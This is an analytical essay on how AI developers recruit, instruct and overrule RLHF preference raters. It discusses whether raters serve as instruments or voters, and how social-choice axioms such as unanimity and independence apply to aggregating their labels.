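Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained InstructGPT on the preferences of a particular group of raters, and that the instructions, the paid job and the employer all influenced those preferences. They add that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", since they wrote the instructions and answered the questions about edge cases. OpenAI's customers also influenced the labels, because they supplied most of the prompts.

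In the same paper, Ouyang and colleagues make a suggestion that fits the voter view better. They say that developers might give more weight to raters from a minority group when text disproportionately affects that group. Stiennon and colleagues similarly argue that, on tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, the raters should include members of the groups it will affect. The researchers who trained raters to match their own judgments did not think this was the right way to settle every question.

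By February 2023 OpenAI was defending ChatGPT against complaints of political bias, and it put more emphasis on control. Its blog post *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) described fine-tuning its models with "human reviewers who follow guidelines that we provide them". The guidance ranged from specific instructions, such as not to complete requests for illegal content, to broad advice, such as to avoid taking a position on controversial topics. OpenAI met the reviewers every week to answer questions and clarify the guidance.

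In its guidelines, OpenAI told reviewers not to favor any political group, and it called any biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features". It also planned to publish aggregate demographic information about the reviewers, because it considered their backgrounds another possible source of bias. If ChatGPT had picked up its reviewers' political leanings, OpenAI would have regarded that as a fault in the process. Someone who saw the reviewers as voters might conclude instead that OpenAI had recruited an unrepresentative group.

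The post was a public response to criticism, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted reviewers to do than of what reviewers did. OpenAI also wanted the public to have a say in the rules for ChatGPT's behavior, which is different from letting reviewers follow their own politics.

### Looser and narrower instructions

Other developers gave raters more freedom. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). They chatted with a model and chose between two possible replies at each turn, picking the better one in the helpfulness task. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply.

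Anthropic also recruited differently. The researchers invited experienced US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and looked closely at the roughly 20 most prolific, who had produced about 80% of the data. They judged these workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, because they expected good writers to be good at judging replies too. The researchers didn't select anyone for agreeing with them, though they banned a few people for very low-quality work.

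Bai and colleagues later checked how often researchers and crowdworkers had agreed, and found a rate of about 63%, which they called poor. They had hoped that diverse data and "the wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking. Their reward models greatly outperformed ordinary language models on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that Anthropic had written, and they took this as confirmation that the crowdworkers' data had taught the models "the desired lessons".

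So even here the company wanted a particular result and checked whether it got it. The crowdworkers weren't entirely free either, since the researchers told them that lying isn't helpful and to reward only honest replies. That instruction had limited success. The researchers didn't expect much fact-checking, and crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links.

Bai and colleagues had good reason to leave the terms open, since they thought human feedback was most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down. Detailed guidelines might have raised the agreement rate but captured less of those intuitions.

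DeepMind took the opposite approach with Sparrow, a research chatbot. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) sets out 23 short rules for Sparrow's behavior, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Another prohibits financial advice but allows general answers about investment. The researchers based the rules on published work about possible harms and consulted an in-house legal expert about those on legal, medical and financial advice.

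Each rater in the rule-breaking task saw one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then recorded whether Sparrow did. The researchers kept each rule short enough for raters to understand without other context. In a separate task, raters read an unfinished conversation and picked the reply they thought was best. DeepMind trained one reward model to predict rule violations and others to predict preferences, then used both kinds to train Sparrow.

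This arrangement separates two judgments that OpenAI's raters had to combine. A rater who would have welcomed financial advice could still report that Sparrow had given it, and separately say which reply they preferred. The researchers decided how much a broken rule should count against a popular reply.

Raters still disagreed when asked narrow questions, even though they had completed an interactive tutorial and comprehension checks. The Sparrow researchers report that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether evidence supported a claim, and that some of the requirements were ambiguous. For example, two careful people could disagree about when a general answer about investment becomes financial advice.

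DeepMind also developed guidelines for its teams on commissioning this kind of work. Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* describes these guidelines, under which teams should run a pilot first, choose workers who suit the task, and give them verified instructions or training materials.

### What is known about practice in 2025 and 2026

Developers now often buy preference labels from specialist vendors. According to Lambert, the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions covering priorities and unusual cases. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, with a new batch of labels each week. The buyer uses the first weeks for calibration and expects to discard a larger share of the early labels because of quality problems. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model.

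Lambert warns that a team new to collecting preference labels may see no meaningful gains and still have to keep collecting them until the contract ends. He thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on labels that never contribute to a finished model. Developers evidently feel free to discard labels that don't serve their purpose, which would be unacceptable if the labels were votes.

Some of the vendors' documents have become public by accident. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had left thousands of pages of project material in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarizes the findings. The documents included at least seven confidential manuals for work on Google's chatbot Bard (now Gemini). The manuals listed Bard's weaknesses, such as trouble with complex questions, and explained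 how contractors should address them. Files for Meta set standards for expressiveness in speech. Files for xAI covered at least ten projects, including one with 700 prompts for improving conversation.

Spreadsheets in the same collection listed contractors by name or email address with labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". Others named people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". Contractors were therefore still being checked and removed after the move to large vendors, sometimes by mistake. The summary doesn't define "cheating", so it's unclear whether contractors got the label for disagreeing with a guideline.

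More is known about the political instructions at xAI, which calls its raters "AI tutors". *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, a July 2025 article by the AI accountability researcher Snoswell, discusses them and draws on Business Insider's reporting. The company told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in answers from its chatbot, Grok. Grok was not supposed to impose an opinion that confirmed or denied a user's bias, but it also wasn't supposed to claim that both sides of a debate had merit when they didn't.

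By contrast, OpenAI's 2023 guidelines advised against taking a position on controversial topics. An answer that respectfully describes both sides might be rated highly under OpenAI's guidelines and poorly under xAI's, even by the same person. Published guidelines would let outsiders see such differences. Without them, a reader who knew only the rater's politics could easily misinterpret the rating.

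xAI also changed which material its staff would label. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin (2026), in the Washington Post investigation *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, report that the company originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual material, so as not to teach Grok to produce it. By summer 2025 that had changed, and one person who worked on Grok's image generator was told that labeling AI-made nude images was fine. A human resources note also instructed the team that oversaw the tutors to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit content. These details come from former employees and other people familiar with the company, some of them anonymous, and xAI didn't respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

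According to Engadget, xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 people from its annotation team in September 2025. The company said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold and was hiring in science and technology. Specialists should be better at spotting errors in technical answers, but they probably don't represent Grok's users any better.

Google seems to have moved in the opposite direction with some of its raters. GlobalLogic, a contractor that evaluates Gemini's answers, used to tell raters to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise" in a subject such as coding or mathematics. In December 2024, Android Authority, citing TechCrunch, reported that raters were now told to assess the parts they understood. A layperson can still judge whether an explanation is clear, but may rate a clear but wrong one highly.

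How Google uses such ratings is uncertain. Google told the Guardian, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that its raters "help us measure how well our systems are working" but do not directly affect its algorithms or models. This fits the instrument view, but for testing a model rather than training it. Yet Google told Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models that it had used human preference data in post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. In the center's December 2025 *Google Transparency Report*, Google scored zero for disclosing how it acquires its data.

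Developers commonly keep their instructions to raters secret. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and writes that as of 2026 no openly released model comes with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases. For the leading commercial models, the public has only fragments of guidelines from leaks and former staff. It doesn't know how often current raters agree, how much disagreement gets a rater dismissed, or how many labels still come from people rather than AI graders.

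## What makes a rater an instrument rather than a voter?

Whether a company dismisses raters for disagreeing with it is a good clue to how it understands their labels. A garage can dismiss a brake inspector who keeps passing faulty brakes, but a democratic government can't remove citizens from the electoral roll for voting with the minority. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that developers rarely say which role their raters have, and distinguishes three possibilities.

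### Extension, evidence and authority

On the *extension* model, raters extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. A rater should answer as the designers would. If the designers look at a label and disagree with it, they have no reason to keep it.

On the *evidence* model, raters know something that the designers don't. If a pharmacist marks a dosage as wrong, the designers have a reason to believe it is wrong, and it would be irrational to ignore that just because they had thought otherwise. Ratings can also be evidence of what a community believes or prefers, such as whether Brazilians would find a joke offensive. Designers could learn this from someone who knows Brazilian opinion well, or by asking a representative group of Brazilians and counting the answers.

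On the *authority* model, raters' judgments bind the designers because of who the raters are. The raters don't have to be right, because they are deciding the answer rather than reporting it. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" and suggests that they have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the designers consent, at least implicitly, to be bound by them. A lone contractor has no authority just from being a rater.

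Raters are voters only under the authority model. The extension model is the purest form of the instrument view. The evidence model also fits that view when the specification calls for such evidence. For example, a company that wants correct dosages can use a pharmacist's rating to measure how well an answer meets that standard.

Coyne works out what each model implies for the design of a rating project:

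| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about community views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to select | People likely to judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | A random, representative group |
| What to ask | Which answer best fits company policy? | Given what you know, is this true? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to produce this? |
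| How to check the labels | Gold labels and agreement between raters | Agreement between raters | Neither | Neither |
| How to combine them | Usually one verdict | Usually one verdict | The share of raters on each side | Whatever rule is fair, which needs its own argument |

Suppose 60 of 100 raters call a joke offensive. A company that wants its own standard applied can record "offensive" and treat the other 40 labels as noise. A company that wants to know what the community thinks should keep the 60–40 split, because a single verdict would discard most of what it wanted to learn. Majority rule is the usual default under the authority model, though Coyne notes that some philosophers doubt it.

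Coyne classifies OpenAI's InstructGPT project as extension, and Anthropic's 2022 project and DeepMind's Sparrow as evidence. The Sparrow classification is debatable. Coyne chose it because whether an answer breaks a rule, such as the ban on financial advice, looks like an objective matter. But DeepMind wrote the rule and could presumably decide what it meant in a borderline case. If DeepMind's reading prevailed over the raters', the raters would be extending its judgment, even though the question sounded factual.

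### Four tests

Coyne's models describe what labels are for, which companies seldom state. It is easier to find out how a company treats the people who produce them. Four questions follow from the models:

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence from a sample of opinion | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May the developer overrule the rater? | Yes | Yes, with better evidence | Yes, with better evidence or a change of policy | No, except on grounds agreed beforehand |
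| Does the developer remove raters who dissent? | Yes | Only if they prove unreliable | No | No |
| Does the developer treat disagreement as error? | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Could someone else who knows the guidelines take the rater's place without loss? | Yes | Only with the same expertise | Only if drawn from the same population | No |

Raters can have authority even if the developer has a limited power to overrule them. A judge in the United States, for example, can set aside a jury's guilty verdict if the evidence was insufficient, but not merely because the judge would have voted differently. It also matters whether the developer may overrule its raters, not just whether it does, because a company that never overrules them may never have looked at their labels.

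Raters can still be voters after a developer removes people who click at random, just as the other members of a parliament keep their votes when it expels one for taking bribes. A developer may also keep dissenters and still use them as instruments, because it hopes a diverse crowd will produce better data, as Anthropic did in 2022.

The replacement test shows whether a role depends on a person's knowledge or their standing. If a juror falls ill, an alternate chosen by the same procedure can take over, but a law professor who knows the case better can't. A rater applying a company's policy needs only knowledge of it, so anyone who has learned the policy equally well can take over.

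On the last three tests, a poll respondent looks much like a voter. Pollsters don't remove people for unusual opinions, don't count disagreement as error, and can't substitute an expert for an ordinary respondent. But a government can overrule poll respondents by introducing a tax even after a poll shows that 70% of the public opposes it, which it can't do after losing a binding referendum. Overruling is therefore the most important of the four tests. The other three are better at distinguishing raters who apply a standard from people who report or act on their own opinions.

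### One answer about immigration, three questions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their country should admit fewer immigrants. The answer gives two arguments on each side and recommends neither, but always refers to "undocumented" rather than "illegal" immigrants. A rater who thinks this word choice favors one side has to say whether the answer is neutral.

The company might ask a rater, "Does this answer meet our neutrality guideline?" If the guideline permits either word, the rater should mark the answer as neutral. The company can correct a rater who doesn't, and drop one who keeps making the same mistake. Anyone else who has studied the guideline could do the job, so the rater is an instrument on all four tests. Companies have standards of this sort. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, including immigration.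 OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity standards in its published specification, and used them to develop its scoring rubric.

Alternatively, the company might ask, "Would most people in your country find this answer neutral?" The rater should then set aside both their own opinion and the company's, and say yes if they think most of their compatriots see nothing partisan in the word. Raters who disagree can't all be right, because there is a fact about what most people think. The company can overrule them if a good national survey gives a different answer.

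The developer could also run that survey itself by asking many people whether *they* find the answer neutral. Disagreement would then be part of the result. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Hall suggests companies could measure such perceptions and adjust their models in response. The company would still decide what to adjust, so these users are supplying evidence, not voting.

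Finally, the company might ask, "As a representative of the public, do you think the chatbot should be allowed to give this answer?" If it chose the panel at random and agreed beforehand to abide by the result, each rater is a voter. The company can't overrule the panel on the grounds that its own staff consider "undocumented" a neutral word. If 45 of 100 panelists object, they have lost the vote but haven't made a mistake.

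The wording alone can't create this authority, because a company could address raters as representatives and then discard every label it disliked. Coyne calls such a mismatch between public description and actual design *misattribution*.

### Do raters follow the question they are asked?

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) draw a related distinction in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In *prescriptive* annotation, all annotators must apply the one belief set out in the guidelines, as when a social media company needs posts labeled according to its content policy. In *descriptive* annotation, annotators apply their own beliefs, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. The researchers consider neither approach superior, but they object to datasets whose creators never chose between the two, because the labels don't apply one belief consistently or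 record many beliefs in a form that anyone can interpret.

They tested the contrast with 60 people, whom they randomly divided into three groups of 20. Everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful:

| Question | Further instructions | Agreement rate | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
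| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Based on the figures, people labeling at random, in the same overall proportions as the first group, would have agreed about 67% of the time, only a little less than the group's 73.9%.

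People with detailed guidelines agreed with each other much more often than people who answered the same question with only a short definition. This is good evidence that raters can apply a standard that isn't their own, as the instrument view requires. It doesn't show that they applied it correctly, since a group can share a misreading.

The impersonal question had little effect without the guidelines. People who got only the short definition agreed with one another about as often as those asked for their personal feelings, and the posts that raters disagreed on didn't differ systematically between the two groups. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little instruction tend to rely on their own views. A company that asked whether an answer about immigration "meets the neutrality standard" without explaining the standard would probably get raters' personal opinions.

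Coyne calls the resulting mixture *fragmentation*. One of OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT was to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Raters who read only that sentence could judge harm by company policy, their own views, or what they took to be the public's views. Coyne suggests this confusion may help explain low agreement rates. But OpenAI's raters also had longer guidelines and a chat room, so the sentence alone is weak evidence that they were confused.

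Prescriptive and descriptive annotation correspond only loosely to instruments and voters. In prescriptive work, a disagreement means there is something to fix, because either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. In descriptive work, a disagreement may reflect a real difference of belief or a careless click, and you can't tell which from the labels alone. But a descriptive dataset is still only a survey, which a company can use or ignore. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on one item requires dozens or hundreds of raters, and they cite a project that asked 641 people about only 15 examples.

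Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue that developers should preserve disagreement for its own sake (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself), except where it comes from errors such as misread instructions. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on over 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements came from error alone.

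If that is right, a company that treats every disagreement as error is usually wrong about why its raters disagree. But disagreements that aren't errors aren't necessarily votes either. Xu and colleagues attribute them partly to ambiguity in the task, which better guidelines might resolve. They also note that a court can issue one binding ruling and still publish the dissenting opinions. A company could similarly train on one label and record the others, if only to find out where its guidelines are unclear.

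### Search raters as a precedent

Google has long paid people to judge its search results under written guidelines. There are about 16,000 of these raters, according to Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), an overview for the public. Outside vendors employ them, and they must pass a test on the guidelines. In one task, raters compare two sets of results for the same search, one with a proposed change to the search engine and one without, and say which they prefer and why.

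Google doesn't want its raters to vote according to their personal preferences. In its *General Guidelines* (2024), the manual for raters, Google tells them not to rely on their own opinions, religious beliefs or political views, but to "represent the cultural standards of your rating locale", meaning the place they rate for. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) has the same wording, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, reports that this edition was still current in October 2026.

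Google gives the example of someone in Anaheim, California, who searches for "batman". A page about Batman, a city in Turkey, gets the lowest rating for usefulness, because almost nobody searching from Anaheim would want it. A rater who grew up in the Turkish city and would love to read the page should still give it that rating.

Raters must use Google's definition of harm, and Google warns that some pages people find controversial, one-sided or distasteful don't meet it. On other questions, the same raters report local standards. In Coyne's terms, the job combines extension with evidence about a community.

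Google pools the ratings to measure how well its search engine works, and uses them as examples of good and bad results to improve it. Rijo reports that Pandu Nayak, then a Google vice president, testified in court in 2023 about a combined score for "information satisfaction" that runs from 0 to 100. Nayak estimated that losing Wikipedia altogether would lower the score by about half a point. Data scientists, product managers and engineers review the ratings along with other evidence before Google decides whether to launch a change.

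Google isn't bound by its raters' judgments and can replace them with other people who know the guidelines, the language and the place, so they are instruments by the tests of overruling and replacement. Google says that they "represent" local users, but those users have given them no mandate. Google's program is therefore a precedent for the instrument view, including the version in which a company wants to know a community's standards as well as its own.

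### Jury learning

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) designed a system that gives dissenting raters much more influence. They started with 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. When they reduced the ratings to "toxic" and "not toxic", raters disagreed 35.9% of the time. A standard classifier trained on such data mostly reproduces the majority's view.

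Jury learning trains a model to predict how each of the 17,280 raters would judge a new comment. A practitioner, such as a forum operator, specifies the makeup of a jury (usually twelve people), for example six women and six men. The system draws matching raters at random, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with many juries and takes the median result.

The number of jury seats each group gets can change the verdict. Suppose 30% of one group and 70% of another would call a comment toxic. If the first group makes up 80% of the original raters and the second makes up the rest, only 38% of all raters would call the comment toxic, and a majority vote would label it non-toxic. On a jury with four seats for the first group and eight for the second, an average of 57% of jurors would call it toxic.

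Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyze 16 of them. The share of non-White members was 2.9 times as high in the juries as among the original raters. On average, the juries changed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. The changes were concentrated among divisive comments, with raters disagreeing 46.4% of the time about comments whose decisions changed, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

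Coyne presents jury learning as an example of the authority model. It does well on some of the tests, since the system keeps dissenting raters, treats their disagreement as real, and can't swap a juror for someone who merely knows the guidelines. But the practitioner chooses the jury and can change it after seeing the result. The software also finds the smallest change in membership that would reverse a decision. Gordon and colleagues intended this to show how a jury's makeup affects its verdicts, but someone unhappy with a verdict could use it to choose a jury that would reverse it.

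The system also predicts the jurors' votes rather than collecting them. Its average error is 0.62 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. A rater might never learn that their predicted vote had helped to remove a stranger's comment, or that the prediction was wrong.

Jury learning therefore makes raters' views count, but only as far as the practitioner allows. Gordon and colleagues recognize that a practitioner could exclude a relevant group. They recommend that organizations publish the composition of their juries, and they compare the discussions that might follow to a procedure in American courts for challenging the improper removal of jurors. They also describe an imaginary forum owner who lets community members try out different juries and agree on one. Raters chosen this way would have a better claim to authority, especially if the owner couldn't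 later change the jury alone.

### Can a rater be both?

Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent". Raters with authority must be independent of the designers, who undermine that independence if they select raters for agreement, train them on worked examples and override their mistakes.

Mixtures of extension and evidence usually fail too, because a rater can't aim at both the designers' opinion of what is harmful and the truth about it when the two differ. Coyne allows an exception when the designers want precisely the truth or the community's view, because a rater who finds it is also doing what the designers want.

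Authority and evidence are the easiest to combine. Coyne borrows from the philosopher David Estlund, who compares political representatives to juries. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get the facts right and because their members are chosen at random.

A developer that promises to follow community standards seems at first to be a counterexample to Coyne's claim about authority and extension. Suppose its specification says the chatbot should swear only as much as people in the user's country find acceptable. The company asks 1,000 randomly chosen Irish people about an answer containing a mild swear word, and 700 approve. It keeps the 300 dissenters in the sample and doesn't consider them mistaken. The respondents' opinions help determine how the chatbot behaves, yet they are also carrying out the company's specification.

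These people are still instruments, because the company uses them to sample opinion. If it found a more accurate survey, it could use that instead without depriving anyone of a vote. It could also rewrite the specification next week to ban swearing altogether. Coyne permits this combination of extension and evidence, so the case doesn't refute the claim.

The claim is harder to defend if the specification requires the chatbot to do whatever the Irish panel decides, and the company commits itself to this for two years. The panelists now have authority because the designers wanted them to have it. Coyne accepts that authority can arise this way, since the designers' consent is one of the conditions. It is still inconsistent for the designers to be bound by a judgment and also free to overrule it.

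That narrower claim allows both roles to exist in one company. A panel could vote on a rule about swearing, and raters hired later could apply it. Those raters would be instruments no matter who had written the rule. The same person could do both jobs, as a traffic officer who voted for a higher speed limit still has to enforce the current one.

Coyne also looks for *self-defeat*, where parts of a rating project work against each other. For example, a company that wants to learn community standards shouldn't remove raters for disagreeing with its designers. Coyne finds a minor case in InstructGPT's screening test, where the researchers rewarded agreement with their own judgments but also asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognize. Coyne sees no coherent mixture that would explain this, but the exception for designers who want the truth seems to explain it fairly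 well if the researchers wanted help with material they might have missed.

### Does being an employee settle it?

Working for the developer may not be enough to make raters its instruments. Coyne considers the related objection that people who answer to the designers can't have authority over them, and replies that governments create agencies that make decisions independently or even supervise the government.

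Pay usually doesn't show whether a rater is an instrument or a voter. Courts pay jurors, and the state pays judges who rule against it. Volunteers who count birds for a national survey are unpaid, but they are measuring the bird population, not voting on it. The terms of the job matter more. To give its raters authority, a company would have to choose them by lot or in some other representative way, commit to accepting their decisions before seeing them, and give up the power to dismiss raters for what they decide. OpenAI did nearly the opposite with InstructGPT's raters.

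The four tests identify the role a developer has given its raters, not the role it should have given them, so they can't settle whether OpenAI ought to have given those raters a vote. But it is hard to see why a few dozen contractors would be entitled to decide how a chatbot treats millions of other people. A complaint about the lack of a vote is more convincing when made on behalf of everyone the chatbot affects.

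## Which axioms still matter if raters apply a specification?

A company whose raters apply its specification still has to combine their labels, and whatever formula it uses will satisfy some axioms of social choice and violate others. Most of these axioms protect voters from unfair treatment, but these raters aren't expressing preferences of their own that the company could treat unfairly. An axiom still matters if violating it would make the combined labels a less accurate measure of the specification.

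### Anonymity and unanimity

Anonymity is the easiest axiom to give up. Suppose one rater matches the company's gold labels 95% of the time and two others match them 60% of the time. The first rater picks answer A and the other two pick B. Counting each label equally gives B. But if the raters make mistakes independently, and A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, A has about an 89% chance of being the better answer. The company should follow the accurate rater, even though giving one voter more weight than the others would be unacceptable in an election.

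Equal weights are still a sensible default when the company doesn't know who is accurate.

Unanimity remains more useful, but as evidence of which response better fits the specification. If five independent raters are each right 84% of the time, all five are wrong on only about one pair in 10,000. But raters can share a mistake. Suppose one pair in fifty contains an error that every rater misses, such as an invented reference in a fluent answer. Then nearly 5% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong. A company that looks up the reference and finds it was invented has good reason to overrule all five raters. If it often has to overrule unanimous raters, though, the guidelines are probably at fault.

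### Is a developer that overrules its raters a dictator?

In Arrow's theorem, a dictator is one of the voters, and Mishra keeps this definition when applying the theorem to RLHF. The developer doesn't vote, so it can't be a dictator in this sense. If the developer ranks A above B whatever the raters think, no rater is a dictator either, because a rater who prefers B doesn't get it. Independence also holds, since nobody's opinion of C affects that ranking. But the developer violates unanimity, because A ranks above B even if every rater prefers B.

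If the developer's own ranking counted as another ballot and always prevailed, the developer would be a dictator in Arrow's sense. Unanimity would then hold, because the ballots couldn't be unanimous unless the developer agreed. If only the raters count as voters, a developer that overrules them when they all agree violates unanimity instead. Neither violation is a fault on the instrument view, because that view allows the developer to overrule its raters.

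Overruling raters can still damage the data. Suppose every rater ranks three answers B, C, A, and a manager reverses only the labels that compare A with B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so a Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score. The scores no longer reflect the raters' unanimous judgment that B is better than C, which the manager never questioned. Someone who corrects one comparison also needs to check the related ones.

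### Unrestricted domain

Voters may rank the alternatives in any order, so a voting rule has to work for every possible combination of ballots. If raters are all applying the same ordering and differ only because of errors, some combinations become very unlikely.

Suppose the company's standard ranks three answers A, B, C, and the majority label on each pair is right with probability *q*, independently of the other pairs. The labels form a cycle if only the A–C label is wrong, or if it is the only one that is right. The probability of a cycle is therefore

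$$q^2(1-q) + q(1-q)^2 = q(1-q)$$

If a single rater judges each pair and is right 70% of the time, the probability of a cycle is 21%. With 25 such raters on each pair, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and the probability of a cycle falls below 2%. A company that can afford enough labels will seldom see a cycle, so it doesn't need a rule that handles cycles well. This conclusion depends on raters making independent mistakes and being right more often than not.

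### Strategyproofness and neutrality

A voter may misreport their preferences to get a better result. Raters usually have little at stake in how a chatbot writes, but they care about getting paid. Dai and Fleisig suggest that poor incentives and incomplete directions may be more common problems than strategic raters. If raters are instruments for applying a specification, the main question is whether they earn the most by judging honestly.

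Paying raters to agree with each other can fail this test. Suppose a rater thinks the shorter answer meets the guidelines better but expects 70% of colleagues to choose the longer one. The rater will earn more by choosing the longer one. Paying raters to match gold labels gives them a reason to work out what the company wants, provided they can't tell which items the company is checking.

Some raters may still want to influence the model, perhaps for political reasons. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes work by Kleine Buening and colleagues on raters who manipulate noisy labels. The group proposes the Median-of-MLEs, an approximately strategyproof method that uses a median, which one extreme rater can't easily move. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of scores that makes the observed labels most probable.)

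The paper's main example of a strategyproof rule is *random dictatorship*, which picks one ballot at random and follows it. Lying can't help a voter, because a ballot only matters if the rule picks it, and then the voter would want it to be honest. But this protection would make a company's measurements much less accurate. If raters are independently right 84% of the time, random dictatorship is also right 84% of the time, while a majority of five is right about 97% of the time.

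*Neutrality*, another common axiom, requires a rule to treat the alternatives alike, so if every voter swaps A and B on their ballot, A and B must swap places in the result. A specification isn't neutral in every sense, since its purpose is to favor some answers over others. A company could, for example, break ties in favor of the more cautious answer. But a rater's label shouldn't depend on which answer appears first on the screen. Suppose 70% of raters choose A when it appears first, and 50% choose it when it appears second. The company can show each order half the time, which gives A an average of 60% and favors neither position.

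### Two conditions called independence

Arrow's independence axiom shares its name with an assumption behind the Bradley–Terry model. Arrow's axiom applies to rules for combining different people's ballots, and it requires that where voters place C not affect how the rule orders A and B.

The other condition, which the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959, concerns the probability of choosing each item from a menu. Adding C to the menu may make both A and B less likely to be chosen, but it must not change the odds of choosing A over B. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) shows that applying Luce's condition to a menu of two items gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

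In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show how Luce's condition can fail. Suppose half of a group loves dogs, half loves cats, and each person chooses "dog" or "cat" as the better guess at their favorite pet. The group splits evenly. If "feline" is added as a third option, the dog lovers still choose "dog", but the cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline". "Dog" now gets 50% and "cat" gets 25%, so the odds of "dog" against "cat" have changed from 1:1 to 2:1. A model that assumes Luce's condition and starts from equal scores for all three words would wrongly predict a third each.

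Luce described his condition as a natural probabilistic version of Arrow's. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) found an exact connection between Luce's condition and a different idea that Arrow also used, that a single chooser's choice shouldn't change when somebody adds options the chooser wouldn't pick. Arrow's condition is about combining several people's rankings. Bradley–Terry fitting assumes Luce's condition but violates Arrow's, since it can rank answers by their Borda count.

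Arrow's condition loses most of its appeal on the instrument view, because comparisons with C can be evidence about A and B. Suppose nobody has compared A with B, but A beats C 90% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Those odds are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so the Bradley–Terry model gives odds of 6 to 1 (about 86%) that a rater would choose A over B. A surveyor similarly finds the height difference between two hills by measuring both against a third point. If direct comparisons of A and B later give a very different figure, a single scale doesn't describe the raters' judgments well.

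Luce's condition matters whether raters apply a specification or cast votes, because a bad measuring formula produces bad measurements. Xu and colleagues tested it with questions such as whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5's answers were usually more concise and GPT-4's more informative. When a large majority preferred GPT-4's answers, a reward model trained on pairs of answers correctly scored GPT-4's higher. But a reward model trained on menus of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers scored GPT-3.5's higher, even though a large majority still preferred GPT-4's.

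For example, suppose 70% of raters correctly judge that the three informative answers meet the specification better than the concise one, but see no difference among the three. Each informative answer gets about 23% of the choices and the concise one gets 30%, so the model ranks the concise answer first. The result is the same whether the other 30% of raters have different tastes or made a mistake. Xu and colleagues note that the problem isn't pronounced when raters compare only two answers at a time.

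### Rereading the 60/40 ballots

In the earlier election, 60 raters ranked the answers A, B, C and 40 ranked them B, C, A. A won under majority voting and B won under the Borda count. If these raters are all applying one specification, the company should first ask why only two rankings appeared.

The two clusters suggest that raters understood the guidelines in two different ways. Random slips would probably have produced more variety. Some of the raters who underrated A would have put it in the middle, and a few people would have put C above B, but nobody did either.

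For example, A might be a frank answer about the largest safe dose of a painkiller, B a vaguer answer that refers the user to a pharmacist, and C a clumsier version of B. Sixty raters think the guidelines allow specific doses, and they prefer A. Forty think the guidelines forbid them, so they put A last. The company can settle this by stating whether specific doses are allowed and having the raters label the answers again. If doses are forbidden, B should win, regardless of the 60% who had preferred A. Choosing between majority voting and the Borda count would have hidden the ambiguity without resolving it.

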